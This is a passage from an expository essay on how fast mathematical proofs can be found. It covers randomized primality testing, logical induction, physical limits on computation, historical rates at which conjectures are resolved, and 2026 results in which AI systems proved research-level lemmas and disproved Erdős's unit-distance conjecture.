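Each model tried each problem only once, so a difference of one or two problems could be chance. But the comparison does separate using lemmas from finding them. GPT-5 received the results of more than a million attempts in a list of 38 lines. It had also learned from a great deal of human mathematics. The time it takes to answer includes neither those attempts nor the work behind that mathematics.

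### Testing for primes with random numbers

All of this assumes that a discovery has to end in a proof. In his letter, Gödel also wondered how quickly one could determine whether a number is prime, and one answer involves no proof at all. Gary Miller and Michael Rabin developed it in the 1970s. To test an odd number N greater than 1:

1. Divide N − 1 by 2 until the result, d, is odd, and count the divisions.
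2. Choose a whole number a at random from 1 to N − 1.
3. Find the remainder when N divides aᵈ. Square it and take the remainder again, until there are as many remainders as there were divisions.
4. If the first remainder is 1, or any of them is N − 1, then N passes. If not, N is not prime.

For N = 25, halving 24 three times gives d = 3. If a is 2, the remainders are 8, 14 and 21. The first is not 1 and none is 24, so 25 fails. This proves that 25 is not prime, although it does not reveal the factor 5. If a is 7, the remainders are 18, 24 and 1, and 25 passes. Of the 24 possible choices of a, only 1, 7, 18 and 24 let 25 pass.

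A prime always passes. Rabin proved that if N is not prime, at most a quarter of the choices of a let it pass, so the chance that it passes k independent rounds is at most

1/4ᵏ.

For 50 rounds, this is about 8 × 10⁻³¹.

This is the chance that a composite number passes. To find the chance that a number that has passed is composite, we also need to know how common primes are. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, gives 1/ln N as a reasonable probability that a large number N is prime, before anyone has tested any divisors. For a 300-digit number this is about 1 in 690, or 1 in 345 if we know that the number is odd. After one round, the odds that the number is composite could still be as high as about 86 to 1 under Rabin's bound. After 50 rounds, the probability that it is composite is below 3 × 10⁻²⁸.

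A mathematician is much more likely to make a mistake in an ordinary proof than to get a wrong answer from a random primality test repeated enough times, so it seems unreasonable to say that she doesn't know the number is prime. She could also have a proof, because in 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found a feasible algorithm that decides primality without random numbers. The random test remains popular because it is faster.

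The same approach would not work for most open questions. It depends on Rabin's theorem that if a number is composite, evidence of this is plentiful, so a random choice will probably find some. If Goldbach's conjecture is false, it might have only one counterexample, and no theorem guarantees that false conjectures of this kind have many. Testing random even numbers therefore gives no comparable limit on the chance of error.

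### Putting prices on unproved statements

Mathematicians have opinions about open questions and revise them without a proof. Ordinary probability theory does not allow for this. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. By the laws of probability, a statement must be at least as probable as anything that implies it. If the digit is a 7, that fact follows from anything, including 1 + 1 = 2, so the laws again require logical omniscience, in that a reasoner who obeys them must be as sure of the digit as she is that 1 + 1 = 2.

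The traditional defence of the laws of probability is that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets on which she is bound to lose. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) observe that avoiding every such set of bets is too strict a requirement, because a bookmaker who knows just one logical fact that she doesn't is certain to win. They require instead that no efficient betting strategy can win unlimited amounts from her while risking only limited losses.

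Their algorithm meets this requirement by running an imaginary market. Each statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, and the price of the share is the statement's probability. Every day, the algorithm goes through these steps:

1. A theorem prover adds to its list of proved statements.
2. The algorithm takes the traders next in line from a list of all efficient trading programs and combines their orders with those of earlier traders. Traders further down the list get less weight, and limits on their budgets keep each of them from losing too much.
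3. It looks for prices at which the combined trader can make at most a tiny profit, whatever turns out to be true. These are the day's probabilities.

Such prices always exist because the traders' orders must vary continuously with the prices. A trader may not, for example, buy everything at 49 cents and sell everything at 50.

Traders can profit without knowing which statements are true. Suppose the prover has shown that at least one of two statements is true, and their shares cost 20 and 30 cents. Ten shares of each cost $5 in total and are worth at least $10. If such prices kept recurring, a trader could make unlimited profits, so the algorithm has to stop offering them. The same reasoning applies to any pattern that an efficient program can exploit.

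Suppose a program can efficiently write out a sequence of theorems, one for each day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the probability assigned to the nth theorem on day n approaches 1, however long its proof is. They compare this to how G. H. Hardy came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan. After verifying enough of Ramanujan's unproved claims, Hardy had reason to believe later ones before anyone had proved them.

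The length of the proofs doesn't prevent the algorithm from assigning the theorems high probabilities. Critch's slides, *Logical Induction*, use statements like S, which has no proof in Peano arithmetic with fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols. Choose any computable function f, however fast it grows, and let the nth statement be "this statement has no proof of at most f(n) symbols". If the formal system is consistent, each statement is a theorem with no proof that short. The statements are easy to write down, so the algorithm will eventually give the nth statement a probability close to 1 on day n, although the theorem prover may take vastly longer to prove it.

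"Eventually" is a serious limitation, because the guarantee does not specify when the probabilities become reliable. The algorithm also has what Garrabrant and colleagues call an "abysmal runtime". To limit a trader's losses, for example, it has to consider every assignment of true and false to the statements that is consistent with what the prover has shown, and each additional statement can double the number of assignments. It finds patterns by going through all efficient programs, much as Levin's search does, and users cannot direct it to concentrate on a particular question such as Goldbach's conjecture. Garrabrant and colleagues offer it as a standard for comparing practical methods, not for practical use.

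An early probability may also contain very little information. If no efficient program can predict distant digits of π, the algorithm will learn to give "the nth digit is a 7" a probability of about 10%. That is the right probability for someone who can't work out the digit, but she still hasn't discovered what the digit is.

The algorithm also puts no computable limit on how long one has to wait to become confident of a given theorem. Suppose a computable function could take any statement and any level below 100%, and give a day after which the statement's probability would stay above that level if it were a theorem. We could then decide whether a statement is a theorem by running the theorem prover and watching the statement's probability. If the statement is a theorem, the prover will eventually find a proof. If it isn't, its probability will settle somewhere below 100%, so we will eventually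 see it below a level that a theorem would have passed for good by then. Church and Turing showed that no algorithm can decide whether any given statement is a theorem, so no such function exists.

People can become more confident in a mathematical claim without proving it. In a comment on Yuan's post, the philosopher David Corfield imagines someone who has worked out a formula for the area of the curved surface of a cone with its top cut off, and who is 50% sure that it is right. A friend points out that if the height is 0, the formula gives the correct area for a flat ring. A correct formula was certain to pass this test. If there was a 10% chance that the formula was wrong but would pass anyway, she should now be 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 83%, sure of it. She already knew the area of a ring, so she has learned only that her formula agrees with it.

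Corfield thinks the most important evidence comes from analogies between different parts of mathematics, and he doubts that logical induction explains much about them. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who helped develop the algorithm, replied that the algorithm will learn from any analogy that links two efficiently written sequences of statements. Another commenter, Mike Shulman, found this philosophically interesting but wasn't sure that many of the analogies mathematicians use have that form. His doubt seems justified, since a mathematician often senses that two subjects are alike long before she can say which statements correspond.

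Corfield also quotes the mathematician John Morgan on the Poincaré conjecture, which states that a finite three-dimensional space without edges is a sphere if every loop in it can shrink to a point. Experts had no consensus on whether it was true. Then, around 1980, William Thurston proposed a broader conjecture that included it, and he found separate evidence for the broader one. Experts came to believe both, some twenty years before Grigori Perelman proved them. If confident belief based on good evidence counts as discovery, mathematicians discovered that the Poincaré conjecture was true well before Perelman proved it.

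But such beliefs can be wrong. A standard formula slightly overestimates the number of primes below x for every large x that anyone has checked, and by the early twentieth century the tables suggested that it always would. In 1914 J. E. Littlewood proved that the estimate is too low infinitely often.

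## How many steps can be carried out in a given time

The limits so far are measured in steps or symbols. To convert them into days or years, we need to know which steps can happen at the same time and how fast each step can be done.

### Work and the longest chain

Suppose that Ann is older than Ben, Ben is older than Cal, Cal is older than Dee, and Dee is older than Eve. We want to prove that Ann is older than Eve, and each step may join two facts into one. Someone who works along the line shows that Ann is older than Cal, then Dee, then Eve. That takes three steps, and each has to wait for the one before. Here is another proof, with ">" for "is older than" and lines joining each result to the facts it uses:

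```
Ann > Ben    Ben > Cal    Cal > Dee    Dee > Eve
        \    /                    \    /
       Ann > Cal                 Cal > Eve
               \                 /
                \               /
                    Ann > Eve
```

This proof also has three steps, but two people can do the first two at once, so it takes two rounds instead of three. The total work is the same, but the longest chain of steps that must be done in order is shorter.

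Suppose 1,025 people stand in a line and we know that each person is older than the next, which gives 1,024 starting facts. Any proof that the first person is older than the last takes at least 1,023 steps, because each step joins only two facts. Joining the facts in order along the line makes a chain of 1,023 steps, each depending on the one before. If we join them in pairs instead, the number of facts halves each round, so the longest chain is only 10 steps. With p machines, a proof with W steps and a longest chain of D steps takes at least W/p rounds and at least D rounds. Four machines therefore need at least 256 rounds here. With 512 machines, the proof can be finished in 10 rounds, and using more machines, even a million, can't reduce that number.

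Some theorems can only be proved through a long chain of steps. In the toy system with strokes, every new line comes from a single earlier line and adds one stroke to the left of the equals sign. A theorem with 1,002 strokes on the left needs 1,000 steps in a row, however many machines work on it.

Searching is easier to divide, because different machines can try different routes. But when a search builds on its own results, some steps must still wait for earlier ones. In the theorem-discovery program of Ota and colleagues, many attempts within a generation could in principle run at once, but the second generation could not start until the first had supplied its lemmas.

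The chain of dependent steps in proofs written so far, by people or computers, takes very little time to carry out. Even if each of the 17 million lines in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis depended on the one before, a computer that handled a million lines a second would finish in 17 seconds. The chain in the finished proof therefore can't explain why the problem stayed open for 167 years.

### Why more machines do not rescue blind search

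In theory, guessing can avoid the chain of steps. A separate machine for each string of n symbols could check all the lines of that string at once.

In the Parallel RAM, a theoretical model of computing, each processor can start new ones at every step. If each starts one more at every step, a single processor becomes 2ⁿ processors after n steps. Dean and Naibo argue that this is not a "reasonable" model, because an ordinary computer can't simulate it in time bounded by a fixed power of its running time. They cite the computer scientist Peter van Emde Boas, who wrote in 1990 that building machines with unlimited parallelism would involve "severe violations of basic laws of nature". He added that under physical constraints, "all gains of parallelism seem to be lost".

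*Non-Sequential Computation and Laws of Nature* (Vitanyi, 1986) was partly a response to a mistaken claim, in a book on chip design, that a branching tree of processors could solve the travelling salesman problem in time proportional to the number of cities. Theorists often define parallel time as the length of the longest chain of steps, which leaves out the time signals need to travel between machines. But even when packed as tightly as possible, 2ⁿ machines fill a ball whose radius grows as 2^(n/3), and no signal can cross it faster than light.

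If each machine takes up a cubic millimetre, 2¹⁰⁰ of them make a ball slightly larger than the Earth, and light takes about 22 milliseconds to travel from the centre to the surface. For 2²⁰⁰ machines, that journey takes more than seven years. A ball of 2³⁰⁰ machines would be larger than the observable universe.

In time t, a signal can reach only the machines within a distance ct, where c is the speed of light. Their number grows at most as t³. None of them can do more than some fixed number of steps per second, so the total number of steps grows at most as t⁴. A search through 50ⁿ strings therefore takes a time that grows at least as fast as

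50^(n/4).

Each extra symbol then multiplies the elapsed time by about 2.7 instead of 50, so the time still grows exponentially. But parallel machines might search strings up to four times as long in the same time, so Van Emde Boas's "all gains" is too strong if we take it literally.

Even t³ is too high in the long run. Vitanyi shows that in some popular network designs the wires eventually take up almost all the space, which pushes the machines further apart. Gravity also sets a limit, because a ball of machines as dense as water would become a black hole at a radius of about 400 million kilometres, a distance light travels in 22 minutes.

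### How fast a single step can be

A step in an ordinary computer takes it from one state to another that is reliably distinguishable from the first. Quantum mechanics limits how soon this can happen. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, prove that the change takes at least

h/4E,

where h is Planck's constant, about 6.6 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds, and E is the system's average energy above the lowest it can have. A quantum state combines components with different energies, and each component oscillates at a rate proportional to its energy. The overlap between the starting state and the state at time t begins at 1, and the two states are perfectly distinguishable only when it falls to 0. Using an inequality about cosines, Margolus and Levitin show that this cannot happen before 4Et/h reaches 1.

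A system with energy E can switch back and forth between two states at most 4E/h times a second, where h is Planck's constant. For a long sequence of different states, the limit is half that, or about 3 × 10³³ changes per second for each joule.

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the quantum-computing researcher Seth Lloyd applies the higher rate to a kilogram of matter. By E = mc², a kilogram contains about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which allows at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Dividing the energy among N parts doesn't raise this limit, because each part then runs at 1/N of the speed.

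Nobody is likely to get near this figure, because it assumes that all the mass becomes usable energy and that someone can control the resulting plasma, which would be at around a billion degrees. Lloyd calculates that a computer occupying a litre could make at most one error in 10¹⁰ operations without overheating. For ordinary matter that stores one bit per atomic nucleus, he estimates about 10⁴⁰ operations per second.

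These totals are also much larger than the number of steps that can be carried out one after another. When Lloyd's one-litre computer uses all its memory, each bit changes only about 10¹⁹ times a second, and it changes 10¹⁰ times while a signal crosses the computer. Carrying out more steps in sequence in the same time would require concentrating the energy in fewer bits and making the computer smaller. In Lloyd's analysis, the computation becomes entirely serial only when the computer shrinks to a black hole.

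### What physicists have refined or disputed

An older limit, by Leonid Mandelstam and Igor Tamm, uses the spread of a system's energy instead of its average. In *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics* (2009), Levitin and Toffoli combined the two limits and showed that the result is tight, so no stricter limit can be derived from those two quantities alone. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) identifies every system that reaches Margolus and Levitin's limit exactly, and a system in a random mixture of all its possible states never does.

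A more serious dispute is whether the theorem limits computers at all. *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) describes a quantum computer with a built-in clock that records the computation's progress. The clock starts spread over a range of readings about as wide as the whole computation, then drifts forward. Because the range is so wide, each operation barely changes the overall state. The machine passes through only about three distinguishable states, however many operations it performs, and the whole computation takes roughly the minimum time for flipping a single bit.

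Jordan concludes that energy alone doesn't limit computing speed. A limit requires further assumptions, such as a maximum density of information and a maximum speed for sending it. His own clock uses at least one quantum bit per operation, so longer computations need a larger clock. The review *Quantum speed limits* (2017) reports his objection as well as Lloyd's use of the theorem. Lloyd's figures are therefore best read as limits on machines whose every step ends in a distinguishable state, which include conventional computers but not every possible quantum computer.

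### The energy cost of forgetting

Energy also limits computation by turning into heat. Around 1950 John von Neumann suggested that every logical operation must release some. In the early 1960s Rolf Landauer showed that this is true only of operations that lose information, such as erasing a bit. The minimum for each erased bit is

kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Experiments have confirmed the principle, according to *Optimizing optimal transport* (2025).

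If a computer erased just one bit for each string it tried, the entire energy of a kilogram of matter would be enough to try about 3 × 10³⁷ strings. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, that covers every string of up to 22 symbols.

But in principle, a computer doesn't have to erase anything. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that any computation can be done with reversible steps, whose inputs can be recovered from their outputs. Landauer's principle therefore sets no minimum energy for a proof. In practice, machines make errors, and correcting them means erasing information. Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, point out that the energy needed for this grows in proportion to the number of steps, however low the error rate. They also estimate that a modern transistor releases about 10⁻¹⁶ joules per operation, some 35,000 times Landauer's minimum.

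Erasing a bit faster releases more heat. Landauer's minimum applies to a bit erased infinitely slowly, and *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) reviews work on the extra heat released when erasing takes a finite time. Heat can therefore limit how quickly a computer takes steps, even where it does not limit how many it can take.

### What the whole universe could search or write

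Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, estimates how many operations all the matter in the observable universe could have performed since the Big Bang. If the universe has density ρ and age t, light has had time to cross a region of volume about (ct)³, which contains energy of about ρc² × (ct)³. Dividing by ħ, which is h/2π, gives the operations per second, and multiplying by t gives a total of about

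ρc⁵t⁴/ħ ≈ 10¹²⁰.

Lloyd ignores factors of 10 or so and assumes the standard Big Bang model. He also estimates that the universe can store about 10⁹⁰ bits in matter and energy, or 10¹²⁰ if gravity can store information too, though he warns that settling the second figure would require a quantum theory of gravity. *Universal Limits on Computation* calculates that, because the universe's expansion is accelerating, any computer's future capacity is also finite and comparable to Lloyd's figure for the past.

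Suppose someone spends all 10¹²⁰ operations on listing strings in a language of 50 symbols. Even if one operation were enough to write and check each string, she could cover only the strings of up to

120/log₁₀ 50 ≈ 70 symbols.

That length is barely more than the 67 symbols in Ota and colleagues' proof that any statement implies itself. If Jordan's objection meant that the universe could do a billion billion times as many operations, the length would increase by about 11 symbols.

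Choosing steps well helps much more. If the earlier searcher could tell which two of the ten legal choices at each step were worth trying, the same 10¹²⁰ operations would cover proofs of nearly 400 steps.

Good judgement can't help anyone write out a proof that is too long. Some short theorems, such as the statement S with N equal to a googolplex (1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros), have no proof in Peano arithmetic with fewer than a googolplex symbols. If every operation since the Big Bang had written one symbol of such a proof, the number left to write would still be practically a googolplex. The universe couldn't store the proof either, because the proof would need more than the 10¹²⁰ bits available even if gravity could hold information. Matter alone couldn't store even the digits of a googolplex written out in full.

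### Quantum search

In 1996 Lov Grover found a method that lets a quantum computer find the right answer among N possibilities in about √N steps. The method gradually strengthens the component of the quantum state that corresponds to the right answer. No quantum method can do substantially better when the search has no other clues.

Quantum search needs only about the square root of the number of steps that checking every possibility would take, so it can search strings twice as long in the same number of steps. A chain of 10¹²⁰ quantum steps would cover 10²⁴⁰ possibilities, or strings of about 141 symbols instead of 70. But each extra symbol still multiplies the time by about 7.

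Quantum search also gains less from extra machines than ordinary search does. If p machines divide up an ordinary search, it takes 1/p of the time. In a quantum search, each machine looks through N/p of the N possibilities in about √(N/p) steps, so the time falls only by a factor of √p. A million machines make a quantum search only a thousand times faster. Reaching the full 141 symbols would therefore require all 10¹²⁰ operations to run one after another. If they were spread evenly over Lloyd's 10⁹⁰ bits, each bit would change only about 10³⁰ times. Even if every bit were a complete quantum computer, together they would cover only about 10¹⁵⁰ strings, enough for strings of 88 symbols.

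Better quantum methods might exist for proofs with a special structure. But quantum computers can't solve undecidable problems either, because an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum one, though perhaps very slowly.

### Proposals for infinite computation

None of these limits would apply to a machine that could finish infinitely many steps. It could check every even number for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, or every string for a proof of a given statement.

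An imaginary machine spends one second on its first step, half a second on the next, a quarter of a second on the one after that, and so on. It would finish infinitely many steps in two seconds. But if each step ends in a state distinguishable from the one before, halving the time for a step doubles the minimum energy it requires. By the 170th step, the machine would need more energy than a kilogram of matter contains.

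Other proposals keep the machine's speed constant and use general relativity, in which time can pass at different rates for different observers. In 2002 Gábor Etesi and István Németi suggested that a mathematician could fall into a large rotating black hole while a computer outside searched for a counterexample and sent her a signal if it found one. According to the equations for an idealised black hole, she could receive signals from the computer's whole infinite future within a finite time by her own watch. If no signal had come by the end of that time, she would know there was no counterexample.

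The computer would need to run forever with unlimited energy and memory. *Universal Limits on Computation* calculates that only a finite amount of computation is possible if the universe's expansion continues to accelerate, which would rule out such a computer. The place inside the black hole where the observer would learn the answer may also not exist. Calculations suggest that radiation falling in behind her would reach enormous energies there and destroy the structure that the idealised equations predict. Even if she survived, she could not bring the answer back.

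## How long mathematics has taken in practice

Mathematicians have taken decades or centuries to find proofs that a computer can write out in seconds. If such theorems had a minimum delay, the historical record might show a wait that nobody managed to shorten. Two studies have measured how long well-known conjectures stayed open, and in 2026 AI systems began proving research-level statements within hours.

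### Two curves for old conjectures

*Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, by Bergal for the research group AI Impacts, estimates how long conjectures usually stay open. The group collected conjectures from Wikipedia in 2014, recorded when mathematicians proposed and resolved them, and updated the list in 2020.

Averaging the waits for the solved conjectures would give too low a figure, because the slowest conjectures are still open. AI Impacts therefore used the Kaplan–Meier method, which also counts each open conjecture for as long as it has been open. Suppose mathematicians solved one conjecture after 10 years and another after 50, and two more are still open after 20 and 80 years. The average wait for the two solved conjectures is only 30 years. Under Kaplan–Meier, all four conjectures were open for at least 10 years and one was solved then, so we estimate that 3/4 of conjectures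 stay open longer than 10 years. Only two were open for at least 50 years and one of them was solved then, so we estimate that half of that 3/4, or 3/8, stay open longer than 50 years.

The curve for the real conjectures closely fits an exponential with a half-life of 117 years, so half of the conjectures open at any given age are still open 117 years later.

Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, also started from Wikipedia's list. They could date 144 conjectures, of which mathematicians had solved 60 by January 2012. They concluded that they could not reject the simplest model, in which an open conjecture has about a 1% chance of being solved each year, however old it is. If r is the yearly rate, the fraction still open after t years is

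e^(−rt),

and the half-life is (ln 2)/r. A rate of 0.01 gives a half-life of about 69 years. The table compares the two curves.

| | Bergal | Hisano and Sornette |
|---|---|---|
| Rate per year | 0.0059 | 0.01 |
| Half-life | 117 years | 69 years |
| Average wait | 169 years | 100 years |
| Still open after 80 years | 62% | 45% |
| Still open after 167 years | 37% | 19% |
| Still open after 350 years | 13% | 3% |

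By these figures, the 167 years that the Riemann hypothesis stayed open were not unusual for a famous conjecture. Even Fermat's Last Theorem was slow but not extraordinary. The honeycomb conjecture fits the figures much worse. It states that regular hexagons divide the plane into equal areas with the least total boundary. *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved* (2019), a post on the computer scientist Dick Lipton's blog, dates the conjecture to 36 BCE at the latest, and Thomas Hales proved it in 1999. If 1% of open conjectures were resolved each year, about one in 700 million would stay open that long.

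The post also gives a reason to doubt that a conjecture's age makes no difference to its chance of being solved. If you come across a conjecture at a random moment between its statement and its solution, there is a 75% chance that it will last at least another third of its present age. For a 300-year-old conjecture, that means a 75% chance of lasting another 100 years, compared with 37% if the chance of a solution is a constant 1% a year. Conjectures that have survived many attempts are probably harder than average, which favours the higher figure, though nobody comes across conjectures at truly random moments.

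Hisano and Sornette used their model to estimate a 41% chance that someone would settle P versus NP by 2024. At a constant 1% a year, that is the chance of a solution at some point in the 53 years after Cook stated the problem in 1971. But the problem was still open in 2012, and the same rate gives only about an 11% chance of a solution between then and 2024, so it is unsurprising that it stayed open.

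### What the curves can show about a minimum

Taken literally, the exponential model has no minimum delay, because the share of conjectures still open starts falling immediately. If every conjecture needed at least 20 years, that share would stay at 100% for 20 years before it began to fall. In the model, if mathematicians solve 1% of the open conjectures each year, they solve almost 10% within ten years and a few within days.

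The exponential model is also incompatible with a long series of steps that every proof must go through. Suppose that each proof needed ten discoveries in order, and that each discovery had a constant chance of being made and took ten years on average. The average wait would still be 100 years, but only about one conjecture in 20,000 would be proved within 20 years, compared with 18% under the exponential model.

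This would be good evidence against a common minimum if the records of quick solutions were reliable, but they are the least reliable part of the data. Hisano and Sornette suspected that their list was missing many conjectures, so they left out every wait of less than 20 years before fitting the curve. The remaining data could not reveal a minimum of ten years, for example. They also tried three other families of curves and found no significant difference in fit. One was the lognormal, which makes an almost immediate proof far less likely than the exponential does. Bergal's list also underrepresents quick solutions, since a conjecture proved within a month rarely becomes famous enough for an encyclopedia.

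Even a perfect exponential curve wouldn't rule out the possibility that each conjecture has its own fixed minimum time. If those minimums were exponentially distributed, with many short ones and a few very long ones, and mathematicians always finished as soon as they could, the curve would look exactly the same. We therefore can't infer from the curve for a whole group whether anyone could have solved a particular conjecture sooner.

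The choice of conjectures also distorts the figures, in both directions. Bergal notes that especially hard conjectures may become better known, which would make the typical wait look too long. Old conjectures may also be more memorable if they have been solved, so the list may omit old ones that are still open, which would make the wait look too short.

Lists of conjectures also underrepresent long waits because mathematics has been growing. Hisano and Sornette found that the number of new conjectures grew by about 2% a year, roughly in line with world population. At that rate, half of all the conjectures ever stated are less than 35 years old, and only about 2% are more than 200 years old. Waits of 200 years will therefore be rare in any list, even if most conjectures need that long. Hisano and Sornette say that this growth "essentially hides the true distribution".

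Years are also a poor measure of how much work a conjecture has received. At 2% a year, the number of mathematicians would grow about tenfold in 117 years. If they had all worked on the same conjectures, solutions should have come faster. But the number of conjectures grew too, so each may have received about as much attention as before. The dates alone don't show whether a conjecture stayed open for a century because it needed a century of thought or because a few people thought about it for a week each year.

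### Unpublished lemmas in the hands of machines

A fast solution is better evidence about the minimum time than a slow one. If a system proves a statement in an hour, the minimum elapsed time for a proof, not counting training, is at most an hour.

In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten questions from their own research in *First Proof*, to test AI systems on problems whose answers the systems could not have seen. Most were lemmas for larger works. The group had a proof of about five pages or less for each, and kept the proofs encrypted for about a week while anyone could try the questions. They remark that a typical mathematician might create and answer only a few such questions a year.

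The best public models proved two of the ten problems in the group's own tests, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. During the week, outsiders built networks of models that checked one another's work, but these proved only one more. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that OpenAI, which used its own models, thought at least five of its attempts were probably correct, based on feedback from experts. The organisers did not formally grade anyone's answers.

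In the next round, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026, *First Proof Second Batch*) ran four AI systems themselves on ten new problems, allowing up to 24 hours and no human help. Each problem had a human proof of at most eight pages. About 30 specialists graded the answers without knowing which system had produced them, and at least two read each answer.

| System | Cost of the run | Running time |
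|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zürich and Aarhus) | $3,186 for nine problems | 22.9 hours |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | $4,799 | 23.1 hours |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | $117 | 5.8 hours for nine problems |
| Momus (Princeton) | $1,014, estimated | 7.8 hours |

The referees accepted at least one answer, with at most minor corrections, for seven of the ten problems. The best answers to two others needed major repairs, and no system made substantial progress on the last. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reported that the best single system solved six.

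ChatGPT worked through its problems one after another, averaging about 39 minutes each. One of its accepted proofs cost $13. A contributor estimated that a strong graduate student in the field would need two or three weeks to prove and write up another of the ten problems. Some publishable lemmas can evidently be proved in much less time than people normally need.

The systems had learned from a huge mathematical literature before the timing began, and they did best on problems that resembled published results. Three of them solved a geometry problem by adapting the contributor's earlier paper on a similar question, and two of these answers reused the paper's labels without citing it. But in probability theory, one system found a correct proof by a new approach that impressed the referees.

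Spending more sometimes helped. On another problem in probability, ProofCouncil found a correct and partly new argument at a cost of $712, while ChatGPT's $16 attempt relied on a lemma that its cited sources do not contain. But the most expensive attempt in the test, at $951, was on the problem that no system solved. ProofCouncil made some progress, then reduced the problem to an inequality it could not prove. ChatGPT cited an existing paper for a theorem that was practically the one it had to prove, and deduced the answer from that theorem.

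A failure of this kind doesn't show that a problem needs a long time either. In April, the organisers tried public models on all ten problems with a limit of 30 minutes, and they solved none. About a month later, longer runs and a model that wasn't in the earlier tests produced acceptable answers to seven.

These times cover only the last stage of research. Abouzaid and colleagues point out that mathematicians must first work out what the question is and develop the concepts needed to answer it. Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, for example, depended on William Thurston's new way of thinking about geometric objects and on Richard Hamilton's theory of how they change. When a famous conjecture stays open for a century, that preparation may take up most of the time. In First Proof, the contributors had already done this preparation and knew that each problem had a short proof.

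### An eighty-year-old question about distances

Nobody knew in advance that there was a short answer to the unit-distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. It asks how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. Points spaced evenly along a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. By choosing the scale of the grid more cleverly, Erdős obtained

n^(1 + C/log log n)

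pairs for some constant C. As n grows, the exponent falls towards 1. He conjectured that nobody could do essentially better, so that for any fixed exponent above 1, even 1.001, the number of pairs would eventually be smaller than n to that power.

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. The model proved that, for infinitely many values of n, some arrangement has at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number greater than 0. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. The resulting exponent, 1.014, is only slightly above 1, but unlike Erdős's exponent, it does not approach 1 as n grows.

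OpenAI says that the model was general-purpose and that it had tried the model on a collection of Erdős's problems. Alon, Bloom, Gowers and several colleagues checked the argument and published a shorter version. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), they write that the model produced the mathematics in one attempt, and that people then used another OpenAI system to improve the exposition. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the running time, the cost, or the number of problems in the collection that the model failed to solve. Without that last figure, we can't turn the success into a rate to compare with 1% a year.

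Computers have also checked the argument. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a proof of the theorem in 14,831 lines of Lean, which assumes two published results in number theory. An independent version assumes the same two results and has about 33,000 lines. At a million lines a second, the speed assumed earlier for the Riemann hypothesis, a computer would write out the shorter version in 15 milliseconds. Adding proofs of the two published results would take longer, but nowhere near 80 years. The time needed to write out a proof therefore explains almost none of the delay.

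The counterexample took so long partly because mathematicians mostly believed Erdős, and anyone who thinks a conjecture is true has little reason to spend years looking for a counterexample. It also came from a distant field. Erdős's grid can be described using the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems that have more symmetries and so allow many more pairs at distance 1. To show that suitable systems exist, it used a theory that Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich had published in 1964. Geometers may have had to wait until then for the tools, but the tools were available for another 62 years before anyone saw that they applied.

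A later experiment suggests that other systems could also reach the idea. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system of many cooperating AI agents that worked on the same problem, using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access. The paper reports that after 15 rounds the system had independently arrived at the central structure of OpenAI's proof. The rounds had to run in order because each built on the partial results and failures of earlier ones. The output was a 22-page draft, which is weaker evidence than a checked proof. The developers also chose the problem knowing that a counterexample existed, a fact that had taken 80 years to establish.

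### What Dean and Naibo expected

The record is directly relevant to the argument that proofs are inherently hard to find. In 2024 Dean and Naibo knew of no high-profile open question that a computer had settled, and they thought such a result, if it ever came, "may still be a long way off". They predicted that AI would become more important in mathematics but that its influence would be "evolutionary rather than revolutionary".

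Their evidence was three results that computers had obtained by brute force. In 1996 a program settled a question about the axioms of Boolean algebra in eight days. The proof was only 13 lines long, but the successful run had made more than 2.6 million attempts to rewrite one formula as another. In 2016 a computer showed that the numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be coloured red or blue so that no three of the same colour satisfy a² + b² = c², but that the numbers from 1 to 7,825 cannot. This took about four years of processor time, or less than two days if shared evenly among the machine's 800 processor cores. The third result, published in 2024, came from a language model that repeatedly rewrote a short program. After about 2.5 million rounds, one of the programs produced a larger set of points of a certain kind than anyone had found before.

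Dean and Naibo expected later successes to resemble these in two ways. The method would be brute force and take little account of what the problem is about, and the statement would have a simple logical form, such as that a certain finite object exists.

The unit-distance proof does not resemble brute force. It brings ideas from number theory into geometry, and Dean and Naibo themselves list borrowing from apparently unrelated fields among the methods that are typical of human breakthroughs and unlike brute force. The mathematicians who checked the proof could also understand and simplify it. One could call the model's internal reasoning a search, but a person's reasoning is also a search, so if every search counted as brute force, the term would no longer distinguish anything.

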